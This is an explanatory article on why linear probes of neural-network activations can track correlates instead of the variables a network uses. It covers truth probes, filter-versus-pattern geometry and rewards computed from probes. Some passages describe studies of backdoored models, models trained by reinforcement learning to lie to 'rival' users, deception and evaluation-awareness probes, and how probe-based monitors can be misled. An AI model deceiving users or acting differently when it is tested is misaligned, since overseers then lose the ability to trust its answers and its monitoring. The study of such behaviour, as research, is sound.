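# When a Probe Reads a Correlate Instead of the Variable a Network Uses

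## What a probe direction is, and what it means for a network to use a variable

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to predict a concept, such as whether a sentence is true or a request is harmful. Fitting the probe produces a direction, a vector that converts the activity into a score for the concept. Researchers use these directions to study what networks represent, to monitor systems in operation and, more recently, to compute training rewards. Even when a probe scores well on test data, its direction may track either the concept itself or a correlate, meaning a feature that accompanies the concept in some data but can vary without it. In either case, the rest of the network may not use the information.

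### Activations and directions

A neural network computes its output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer turns vectors of numbers, called activations, into new ones. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one activation vector for each token, often with several thousand components.

The layers of a transformer do not replace this vector. They add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the work of one layer as a sum:

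new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

Attention mainly moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. At any layer, the residual stream is the token's initial encoding plus everything the earlier layers have added, leaving aside some rescaling. What a layer adds can therefore stay in the stream even if no later layer uses it.

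A single component of the activation vector often responds to several unrelated concepts, and no operation in the residual stream gives the individual axes a special status, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction v is a vector in the same space as the activation h. Researchers can use v to read a score from the activation by taking the dot product v · h, which multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the results. They can also use v to change the activation by adding a multiple of v to h while the network runs.

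The linear representation hypothesis holds that the same direction can be used to measure a concept and to change it. The dot product of the network's activations with the direction vector measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding the vector to the activations shifts the network's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. The vector that measures a concept best is not mathematically guaranteed to be the vector that changes it.

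### How researchers fit and score a probe

To fit a probe, a researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, runs the network on each, and records the activation at a chosen layer and token. Logistic regression then looks for a weight vector w and a constant b that turn each activation into a probability that the concept is present:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Fitting adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe puts more probability on the wrong label. The resulting w is the logistic-regression direction.

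The mean-difference direction needs no such optimisation:

v = (average of h with the concept) − (average of h without it)

A mean difference is the change in the average activation when the concept appears. Training a classifier may produce a different direction because that direction separates the examples more accurately.

Researchers score a direction on examples they did not use to fit it. Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, depends on where they set the threshold between yes and no. AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two true sentences score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0. The true sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 1 against 2, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Only the order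 of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten would not change the AUROC.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of a model with a planted backdoor, which switched the model to harmful behaviour when a trigger appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues took short prompts in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked if it is doing something dangerous, and computed the mean difference between the two sets of activations. These prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the resulting direction picked out triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that triggered and ordinary inputs lay so far apart in activation space that many different directions would have separated them. This hardly matters for a detector, but it means that a nearly perfect AUROC can fail to show which direction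 carries the concept.

### Where linear probes came from

According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), language-processing researchers were already training classifiers on internal representations in 2015. The linear probe in its general form goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a separate linear classifier at many points in image-classification networks and compared the errors. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block measured.

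That pattern arises because a probe measures how easily a simple classifier can extract information, and deeper layers make the category easier to extract, even though a layer cannot add information about the image that the layer below it lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a picture of a lion. A printout of the image file's raw code contains at least as much information as the picture, but nobody could quickly spot the lion in it.

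Their experiments also give a reason not to read too much into an accurate probe. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, passing the images through randomly initialised layers lowered the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent before any training. The probe could therefore decode the digits easily, though the network had not yet learned to do anything with them.

### Steering and ablation

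Evidence about use has to come from changing the activations and watching the output. Steering adds a direction while the network runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. If steering along a supposed "refusal" direction makes a chatbot refuse harmless requests, something along that direction influences refusal.

Ablation takes information away. For a single direction, the usual formula subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

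h′ = h − ((v · h) / (v · v)) v

Afterwards v · h′ is zero for every input, so a probe that reads along v gives every input the same output. Other forms of ablation replace activations with zeros, an average, or values from a different input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer a brain region's function from the deficits that follow damage to it. The paper adds that ablation can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

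Both tools can give misleading results. An added vector may disturb several features at once and produce the expected behaviour through an unintended mechanism. An ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the network ignored the concept, because a redundant copy elsewhere may have sustained the behaviour.

### Present, decodable, used

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that scores job applicants from their résumés. Suppose one applicant mentions captaining a women's rowing team. Three separate claims about gender are then possible.

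Gender is present in the input if the résumé reveals it. Anyone can check this by reading the page, without opening the network.

Gender is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations at some layer. This depends on the network's internal state, so gender may not be decodable even when it is explicit in the résumé, as with the lion in the raw code. A linear probe may also miss information that a more flexible classifier would recover.

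A network uses gender if changing its representation of gender changes the applicant's score in the way we would expect if the score depended on gender. Fel and colleagues point out that an outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender but cannot see whether the score depends on it. Determining that requires examining the network's own computation.

A probe can decode a variable that the network doesn't use, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the remaining layers compute the applicant's score from the activation h as u · h + c, where u is a fixed vector and c a constant. Moving h by α along the gender direction v changes the score by α(u · v). If u · v is zero, this move has no effect on the score, even if a probe along v identifies every applicant's gender without error. In real networks the remaining layers are not linear, so researchers have to measure the effect. They can delete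 the gender coordinate, or replace it with another applicant's, and compare the scores. The comparison is informative only if the edit changes the encoded gender and leaves the rest of the encoded résumé intact.

If most of the women in the probe's training data attended one of a few colleges, a probe fitted to gender labels could follow college, a correlate of gender, and still do well on held-out résumés from the same pool. Ablating its direction might change the hiring score, and the researcher might conclude that the network uses gender when it uses college. An intervention shows that something along the direction matters to the output, but it doesn't identify which variable that is.

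### What probe accuracy can support

Published advice on this is fairly uniform. Sharkey and colleagues, from more than a dozen institutions, warn that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, and that researchers should use them only to generate hypotheses, which they then test with interventions. They consider spurious correlations a considerable danger because activations have so many dimensions in which a classifier can find an accidental match. They recommend testing probes on data that differ from the training data in ways relevant to the task.

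Barez and colleagues reach the same position almost two years later. They accept probes for showing that information is present, comparing layers and flagging cases that deserve a closer look, but not as evidence that a network uses a property or as a way to evaluate a system's alignment or safety. A low probe score also does not prove that the property is missing.

One common safeguard is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher trains a second probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's. A small difference suggests that the real probe succeeds by memorising. The check doesn't detect a probe that reads a correlate. In the résumé example, the activations do encode the college, so a probe that follows it would easily beat the random-label baseline.

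Sharkey and colleagues allow that a merely correlated direction can be acceptable for practical work if the correlation also holds on the data where the probe will be used. For example, a probe that correctly flags when a backdoor is active is useful even if nobody knows what it responds to.

### Rewards computed from a network's own representations

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers and blocked the probes' training signals from reaching the network. Under future work, they considered training a network to make some layers less useful to linear classifiers, which would mean "feeding a strange kind of signal back to the model". Several research groups now feed probe signals back to networks.

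Reinforcement learning adjusts a network so that its outputs earn more reward, which works well when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. Checking every factual claim in a long essay is slow and expensive, so Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, propose taking the reward from the network's internal estimate of whether a claim is true. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model. A stronger model with web search labeled claims as supported or invented, and they fitted probes to detect likely inventions from Gemma's activations. When a claim looked doubtful, the model in training had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes, trained to imitate the stronger model's grading, supplied part of the reward for retractions and corrections. These probes combine activations from several tokens, so they are more flexible than a single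 dot product.

Prasad and colleagues argue that this design also limits some familiar failures. A large reward model can fit limited data with many different rules, some of them wrong, whereas a small probe on features the network already has can express far fewer. They say that interventions that systematically change a network's behaviour would support the stronger claim that the network uses a variable. But they choose probes mainly by AUROC, supplemented by checks that the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, and these test whether the variable can be decoded.

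Fel and colleagues extend the idea to two kinds of penalty. One discourages a network from expressing a concept in its outputs or activations. The other discourages it from relying on the concept, so that a résumé screener may represent gender but must not use it to score applicants. Both papers come from Goodfire, a company that develops such methods. Its *Intentional design* presents them as a way to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data.

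Designs differ in which model's activations the probe reads. Prasad and colleagues compute the training reward from the original model, not from the copy that is learning. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) similarly uses a probe on a frozen reference model to rank the valid training tasks that a generator model produces. Because the probe reads a frozen model, the learning model cannot raise its reward by changing its own activations. Freezing does not affect whether the probe's direction tracked the right variable in the first place.

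Fel and colleagues state that their reliance penalties are specified only as precisely as the direction they use. The same is true of a reward based on a direction. If a direction fitted to truth labels partly follows a confident tone, then a confident tone earns reward. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI* raises a similar worry about how anyone would know that certain activations stand for human flourishing, a much more ambitious target, and not for a person saying the words "human flourishing".

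A correlate is also a bigger problem when the probe's score is used as a training reward than when it is used only for monitoring, because a reward changes which outputs the network produces. It may favour outputs that make false claims in a confident tone, which can break the correlation that made the probe accurate.

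## When the training labels cannot tell the concept from a correlate

The résumé probe could follow college instead of gender because the two labels agreed on most of its training examples. Such errors come from the probe's training data, and they can occur whether the network represents the concept clearly or not at all.

### High accuracy without the concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) ran an early controlled test in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In their dataset, sentences with negation words such as "nobody" or "never" are more often contradictions. They trained the model only on examples without these words, so that it had no reason to represent them, and then fitted a probe to detect negation words from its activations.

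Kumar and colleagues varied κ, the share of examples in the probe's data on which the two labels agreed. The labels agree when an example has both a contradiction and a negation word, or neither. At κ = 0.5 the labels are unrelated, and the probe's accuracy was about 50 percent, which is chance. Accuracy rose with κ, although the network had learned nothing new about negation words. A direction that detects contradictions perfectly and carries no information about negation words will still give the right negation label on a share κ of the examples, so at κ = 0.9 it would look like a negation detector with 90 percent accuracy.

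The same thing happened with synthetic sentences, where the model's task was to spot number words and the concept was sentence length. When the activations did contain the concept, probe accuracy was about 94.5 percent with unrelated labels and still rose with κ. A correlate can therefore inflate the score of a probe that partly detects its concept.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, built accurate probes from training data that contained no example of the concept. They used ResNet-50, the photograph classifier in which Alain and Bengio had measured probe errors, and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For horses, the procedure runs as follows:

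1. Fit an ordinary logistic-regression probe to 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run this probe on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Fit another probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses, labelling the false positives "horse".
4. Test both probes on the same held-out images, half of which contain horses.

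Over the 148 concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81 percent accuracy and the probes fitted to false positives averaged 74 percent, where chance is 50 percent. The two probes' directions for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions after scaling each to length one, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

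Part of the 0.62 comes from the procedure itself. Step 2 selects images by their score along the ordinary probe's direction, so a probe fitted to those images will lean towards that direction, whatever the direction represents. The 74 percent accuracy is also ambiguous, since a false positive might contain a weak trace of the horse feature itself.

A more direct test is to change the correlate and keep the object. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, and the ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83 to 55 percent. Objects on random backgrounds look unnatural, which may explain some of the drop. But visualisations of the probes also suggest that they rely on the background. The "car" probe responded to roads and vegetation, and the "building" probe often responded to an upper corner of the image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor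 photograph.

### Why a probe uses a correlate it does not need

It would be natural to expect a probe to ignore the correlate if the concept alone gives perfect accuracy. Kumar and colleagues proved that this expectation can fail even under conditions that favour the probe. Their result assumes that:

- the activation splits cleanly into concept features and main-task features, and stays fixed while the probe is fitted;
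- the concept features alone separate the two classes perfectly;
- among the examples closest to the boundary of a concept-only classifier, the main-task features also separate the classes;
- the activations are centred on zero, and the fitting method maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

Under these assumptions, the fitted probe always gives some weight to the main-task features. For example, suppose each activation has two components, the concept c and the correlate r. The positive examples lie at (c, r) = (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative examples at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A direction that uses only c classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1.

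Tilting the direction until it gives c and r equal weight makes it (0.71, 0.71) at length one. The score of the example at (1, 1) rises from 1 to 1.41, and the score of the one at (3, −1) falls from 3 to 1.41. All four classifications are still correct, and the margin has grown from 1 to 1.41, the largest possible for these points. A probe that maximises the margin will therefore weight the correlate as heavily as the concept. The correlate agrees with the label on only half of the examples, but it gains this weight because those examples are the ones nearest the original boundary.

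The result is relevant to logistic regression because, on perfectly separable data and under mild conditions, long enough training moves the logistic-regression direction towards the maximum-margin one. Perfect separation is common when activations have far more components than there are examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found it in the fitting data for all 148 of their concepts. The result also assumes that the features split cleanly into two sets, which is less realistic, and Kumar and colleagues dropped this assumption in their experiments on trained networks.

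A direction that mixes concept and correlate also makes ablation misleading. In one widely used method, researchers fit a probe, remove its direction from the activations, fit a new probe to what remains and repeat. Kumar and colleagues applied this to classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so removing the concept should have changed nothing. On the synthetic sentences, accuracy on the main task eventually fell to 50 percent at every κ, and it fell faster when κ was higher. On the contradiction task, it fell to chance at every κ above 0.5. A researcher who took these drops as evidence of use would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers relied on the concept.

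Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. On the synthetic sentences at κ = 0.8, when main-task accuracy began to drop, changing the concept in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The partial removal had mixed the two sets of features and caused a classifier that had ignored sentence length to depend on it.

Kumar and colleagues also trained networks directly against a probe, changing the activations so that the probe could no longer predict the concept. On the contradiction task, this reduced the network's reliance on negation words but left much of it in place. When they started from a classifier that did not rely on negation words, the training made it start relying on them. The probe's accuracy was a poor measure of how much of the concept had been removed. Even complete removal would leave the accuracy near κ, because the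 main-task features still predict the concept's label.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Truth has unusually many correlates. A true statement in a typical dataset is also widely believed, easy to look up and written in an encyclopedic style. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) added the word "not" to such statements to test whether probes trained on the original versions had learned to detect truth.

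Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a method that Azaria and Mitchell had published earlier in 2023. Its probes are small four-layer neural networks, which are more flexible than linear probes. The researchers trained them on activations from LLaMA 30B, a language model from Meta, using true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. They tested the probes on subjects left out of training, and then on negated versions of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The accuracies below cover the three LLaMA layers they tested.

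| Subject of the test statements | Affirmative statements | Negated, after training on affirmative statements only | Negated, after adding negated statements about the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data also included labeled affirmative versions of the test statements, such as "The earth orbits the sun." The probes were trained on these and on several hundred negated sentences about companies, but they still did little better than chance on negated facts.

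A probe for "true and contains no negation" would label every negated statement false and get about half of them right. To score below that, at 37 percent, a probe must often give a negated statement the label that is correct for its affirmative version. A feature such as "these words belong together" would produce that pattern, because "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together with or without "not". The experiment shows that the probes did not detect truth in general, though it does not identify the feature they did detect.

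Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would have scored well on the original data, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". Labelling errors can even make such a property fit the data better than truth does. One dataset included the statement that humans have five senses, which appears in textbooks but is not clearly true. If that statement is labelled true, a probe for common belief fits the label better than a probe for truth would.

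Doing without labels did not help. Contrast-Consistent Search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes pairs made of a statement and its negation and looks for a score p that satisfies a rule of logic. It minimises the sum of two penalties:

(1 − p(statement) − p(negation))² + min(p(statement), p(negation))²

The first penalty is small if the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small if one of them is near zero. Neither penalty depends on which sentences are true. Levinstein and Herrmann found probes that kept both penalties very low but had accuracies of only 50 to 57 percent. At the last layer, the average score was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. The probe had learned to detect "not", even though the method includes a normalisation step meant to hide that difference.

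Levinstein and Herrmann add that such rules could not single out truth even if the normalisation worked. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is also one. The same holds if any other property replaces common belief.

Confounds of this kind also affect evaluation-awareness probes, which are meant to detect whether a model represents that it is being tested. Test questions, unlike ordinary requests, usually come in a standard benchmark format such as multiple choice. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separately varied the format and context of prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and concluded that accurate probes may be responding to the layout of the prompt. The experiments tested only linear probes on one model, so they leave open whether the model represents the testing context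 in another way.

### A game where the truth and the required answer coincide

In the examples so far, the concept and its correlate agree on most of the fitting data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a case in which they agree on all of it, which the paper calls perfect aliasing. A researcher building a lie detector may face a similar problem, with many examples of a model answering honestly and none of it lying. On honest examples, the true answer and the answer the model is supposed to give are the same.

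Jayabahu's game separates the two. A system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a letter, and the prompt reassigns the letters to the two values on every trial so that a probe for the answer cannot read off a fixed letter.

Each trial has a truth label, which is the secret bit, and a prescribed-answer label, which is the bit the model should report. The two labels are equal on ally trials and opposite on rival trials. Fitting a truth probe on ally trials is therefore the same calculation as fitting a prescribed-answer probe on them, and both give the same direction and the same scores.

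On rival trials, the AUROC for truth is the chance that a random trial with bit 1 scores higher than a random trial with bit 0. The AUROC for the prescribed answer is the chance that a random trial with bit 0 scores higher than one with bit 1, because the prescribed answer reverses the bit. In any such pair, one trial scores higher or the two tie, and a tie counts as half for each side. The two values must therefore sum to one:

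AUROC for prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

This follows from the labels alone, so it would hold for any model and any layer. A report that a truth probe fails badly on rival trials is therefore also a report that a prescribed-answer probe succeeds.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with reinforcement learning. A truthful answer earned +1 with an ally and −2 with a rival, while a false answer earned −1 with an ally and +1.5 with a rival. After training, the model answered rivals falsely on every trial and allies truthfully at least 99.8 percent of the time. Jayabahu then applied logistic-regression probes to the activation from which the model produces its reply.

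At the last layer, the truth probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on held-out rival trials over three training runs, which means it ranked almost every true-false pair in the wrong order. The activations still encoded the truth, because a linear probe fitted to truth labels on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs. Without that second result, the first probe's low score could be mistaken for evidence that training had taught the model to hide the truth or to stop representing it.

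The ally-fitted probe failed only at some depths. In one run, its AUROC fell from 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 to 0.008 at layer 27, whereas the jointly fitted probe reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there. The model's reply is determined in the late layers, so a direction that follows the reply would behave this way. The model made no errors with rivals, so its actual reply always matched the prescribed one, and it is impossible to tell from the data which of the two replies the probe followed.

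Models from the Llama and Qwen families gave similar results after training; their ally-fitted probes had AUROCs of 0.056 and 0.023. Two other models had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Under perfect aliasing, whether a probe follows the prescribed answer therefore depends on the model and the fit.

#### Refitted and frozen probes

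The same ambiguity can create false differences between conditions. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, without further training, 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Fitting a new probe for each wording, as researchers comparing conditions often do, gave rival AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had inverted the model's representation of truth. But when Jayabahu applied the probe fitted under one reference wording, unchanged, to the other 14, its AUROC never fell below 0.875.

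Under one wording, the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the rival trials, ranking them almost perfectly, while the refitted probe scored 0.080 on the same trials, ranking them almost perfectly backwards. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. No test on ally data could have shown that they would differ this way on rival trials.

Freezing a probe is not always the better choice. When Jayabahu moved jointly fitted probes to a version of the game in which the model had to work out the bit, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while newly fitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe uses the same direction in every condition, which may be unsuitable if the activations have changed.

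#### What the game leaves open

The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 changes the number of training examples as well as whether the labels agree. Joint fitting used about 700 examples and ally fitting about 350. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so the gain from separating the labels alone has not been measured. More ally trials could not have resolved the ambiguity in principle, though, because the two labels agree on all of them.

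A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may read a copy of the prompt that the model has carried forward rather than a judgement about what is true. Jayabahu addressed this with prompts that require a comparison. In one, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. In an instructed Gemma model, the jointly fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. However, no model reliably deceived rivals in this version, so the most striking result has not been reproduced there.

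An AUROC of 1.000 also does not show that the model uses the direction. When Jayabahu steered the trained Gemma model along the jointly fitted direction, at most 2 of 1,000 false answers became truthful. The paper shows that a score below chance is not enough to conclude that a model has lost or hidden the truth. It does not claim that aliasing explains the failures of deception probes that other groups have reported.

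### Fitting data in which the candidates disagree

The remedy is to include examples where the concept and the correlate have different labels. For the résumé probe, these are résumés from women who did not attend the usual few colleges and from men who did. In the ally and rival game, they are rival trials with truth labels. For truth probes, they include negated statements. *Truth Is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) includes negated statements in training and reports 94 percent accuracy on simple true and false statements.

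Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured how far probes' scores moved when an irrelevant attribute of the text changed. In three of four settings, probes with statistically equivalent AUROCs differed up to several-fold in this sensitivity. Fitting probes on data in which the attribute and the concept were unrelated removed the attribute's systematic effect on the scores.

One of Klein's results separates the effect of the fitting data from that of language in general. Negation words accompany negative sentiment in ordinary reviews, but first-person writing does not. When Klein made first-person writing coincide with sentiment in the fitting data, the probes picked it up at least as strongly as negation. An attribute can therefore contaminate a probe just because it happened to coincide with the concept in the examples collected, even if nobody would think the two were related.

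The number of disagreeing examples a researcher needs depends partly on the method. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that if a correlate appears in 99 of 100 positive examples, the single exception barely changes the average used to compute a mean-difference direction. A fitted classifier can give that exception more influence. In their experiments, classifier probes became more accurate with more training data, but mean-difference directions did not.

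Such examples may also be rare. Many deception probes learn to separate activations under an instruction to be honest from activations under an instruction to lie. The label then records the instruction, and the model may not have followed it. For trials on which the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, with both instructions equally common, Jayabahu gives the share on which "told to lie" and "lied" agree:

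γ = ½ [(1 − rate of lying when told to be honest) + rate of lying when told to lie]

A Llama model lied on about 12 percent of trials when instructed to be honest and 69 percent when instructed to deceive. The labels for instruction and behavior therefore agreed on a fraction γ = 0.785 of trials and disagreed on about a fifth. To collect 25 disagreements, a researcher needs about 25 / (1 − γ) trials, which is 100 at γ = 0.75 and 2,500 at γ = 0.99. A Gemma model always obeyed, so its γ was 1 and running more trials would not produce any disagreements if it kept obeying.

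Researchers can sometimes write examples in which the concept and its correlate disagree when none occur naturally. Kumar and colleagues recommend counterfactual pairs, made by editing a text to change one attribute while keeping the rest of its meaning. They note that the result depends on how varied the edits are and whether they capture every aspect of the attribute. The weak transfer from negated company statements to negated scientific facts illustrates this difficulty, since the probes' training data included the right kind of exception but in only one subject.

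All of these methods require the researcher to name the correlate beforehand. Klein's diagnostics need labels for the irrelevant attribute. Jayabahu's joint fitting needs known cases of deception, and an operator has none if the model has never been caught lying. Rival trials rule out the prescribed answer as an explanation of the probe's score, but they don't rule out any other feature that agrees with truth on both kinds of trial.

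Some correlates of truth are hard to separate from it in the training data, even after a researcher has identified them. Levinstein and Herrmann observe that a probe's training data must consist of statements people can label with confidence, which leaves out disputed and ambiguous ones. To separate "true" from "accepted by the scientific community", a researcher would need correctly labeled statements that the community is wrong about, and there is usually no better authority to provide those labels.

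## Why the direction that detects best differs from the direction a concept is written along

Even when the training data separate a concept from its correlates, a probe's direction can differ from the direction along which the network represents the concept. An activation carries many features whose contributions overlap, so the direction of the most accurate probe usually differs from the concept's in a way that cancels the other features' effect on the probe's score.

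*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this effect in brain recordings. In its simplest example, sensor A picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and sensor B picks up only the heartbeat. Computing A − B recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Sensor B's weight is as large in magnitude as sensor A's, although sensor B picks up none of the brain signal. A surgeon who read such weights as a map of brain function could operate on the wrong area.

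### Filter and pattern

A filter is the weight vector that best extracts a signal from the measurements. A pattern is the direction in which the measurements move when the signal changes. For the two sensors, the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because a change in the brain signal changes only sensor A's reading.

Fel and colleagues apply the distinction between filters and patterns to network activations. A probe trained to classify is a filter, whereas the mean-difference direction is the pattern, provided the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to compute that direction.

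The filter follows from a short calculation. Let m be the mean difference, and let C be the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how the components of the activation vary together among examples with the same label. A direction w separates the classes well if their average scores lie far apart compared with the spread of scores inside each class:

separation = (w · m)² / (w · Cw)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to w is zero, which requires

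Cw = ((w · Cw) / (w · m)) m

The fraction in front of m is just a number, and rescaling w does not change the separation. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C therefore gives the filter, up to its length:

w = C⁻¹m

This is the solution of linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method. If both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no other classifier is more accurate, and with more data, logistic regression approaches the same direction. The inverse of C reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

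Multiplying the filter by a covariance matrix undoes the tilt. If the two classes are equally common, the covariance Σ of all the activations is C plus a term for the gap between the classes:

Σ = C + ¼ mmᵀ

Σw = Cw + ¼ (m · w) m

Both terms in the second line point along m, so Σw does too. Haufe and colleagues proved a more general result for any linear reader, whatever method produced it. With the score s = w · h,

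pattern = Σw / (variance of s)

This is the only vector that leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the score when it is multiplied by the score and subtracted from the centred activation. It is the pattern of whatever the score measures, which may not be the intended concept.

The filter and the pattern point in the same direction if the activations vary equally in every direction. Fel and colleagues give this as the condition, but a weaker one is enough. Multiplying the mean difference m by C may change its length but not its direction. This holds, for example, if every interfering feature is perpendicular to m and the remaining noise is the same in all directions. A network that represents more features than its activations have components cannot make all those features perpendicular to one another.

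*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) gives a two-dimensional example with one interfering feature and no noise. The filter has to be perpendicular to the interfering feature, so its direction depends entirely on that feature. Rotating the concept's own direction changes only the filter's length and sign.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a concept t is +1 in half of the examples and −1 in the rest, and moves the activation along a = (1, 0). Another feature f moves the activation along b = (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees from a. The activation is

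h = ta + fb + noise

where the noise has a variance of 0.25 in every direction.

A researcher can use a direction w to read an activation or to change it, and f can contaminate both uses. Reading with w gives the score t(w · a) + f(w · b) + noise, so the contamination is the weight on f divided by the weight on t. If w = xa + yb, adding w to the activation has the same effect as changing t by x and f by y, so the contamination is y divided by x.

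#### The other feature varies independently

Let f have an average of 0 and a variance of 4, whatever the value of t. It then moves the activations more than the concept does. Its average is the same in both classes, so it drops out of the mean difference, which is (2, 0), exactly along a. The within-class covariance is

C = 4bbᵀ + 0.25I

where I is the identity matrix. Its rows are (1.69, 1.92) and (1.92, 2.81). The filter C⁻¹m points along (2.81, −1.92), about 34 degrees from a. Without any noise the angle would be 37 degrees, which is perpendicular to b.

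The filter detects the concept much better than the mean difference does. The mean difference weights f 0.6 times as heavily as t, while the filter weights f only about 0.05 times as heavily. If f follows a bell curve, the mean difference classifies 78 percent of examples correctly and the filter classifies 95 percent correctly.

The mean difference is better for pushing because adding a changes only t. The filter (2.81, −1.92) equals 4.25a − 2.4b, so adding it lowers f by about 0.56 for every unit it raises t. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* calls features like f "suppressor variables", which are unrelated to the label but receive weight because they help cancel interference.

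The mean difference also works better for ablation. Removing the component along a leaves no trace of t, but removing the component along the filter still lets a new probe classify 61 percent of examples correctly.

Converting the filter to a pattern recovers the direction of a. The full covariance Σ has rows (2.69, 1.92) and (1.92, 2.81), and multiplying it by the filter (2.81, −1.92) gives (3.87, 0).

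#### The other feature usually agrees with the concept

Now let f be +1 or −1 and match t on 95 percent of examples in each class, so that its average for a given t is 0.9t. The class averages now differ in both features, so the mean difference points along a + 0.9b = (1.54, 0.72), about 25 degrees from a.

The filter lies only about 10 degrees from a. Because f still varies a little within each class, with a variance of 0.19, the formula reduces the weight on b. When used to read, the filter gives f 0.74 times the weight it gives t, compared with 0.97 times for the mean difference. When used to push, it raises f by 0.25 for each unit it raises t, compared with 0.9 for the mean difference. The mean difference is now the more contaminated direction for both uses.

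The gap in accuracy is largest on the examples where f and t disagree. The mean difference classifies 52 percent of them correctly, which is close to guessing, while the filter classifies 70 percent correctly. On the whole dataset, their accuracies are almost the same, at 97.6 and 98.4 percent.

A reader that gives f no weight, (0.8, −0.6), would classify 94.5 percent of examples correctly whether or not the features agreed. It is less accurate than either of the others on this dataset because f is informative about t here. Choosing a probe by its accuracy on similar data would therefore favour a contaminated one. Since f takes only two values, the classes are no longer bell-shaped, and the formula does not give the most accurate direction either. The most accurate direction lies about 11 degrees on the other side of a, and it still gives f 0.44 times the weight it gives t.

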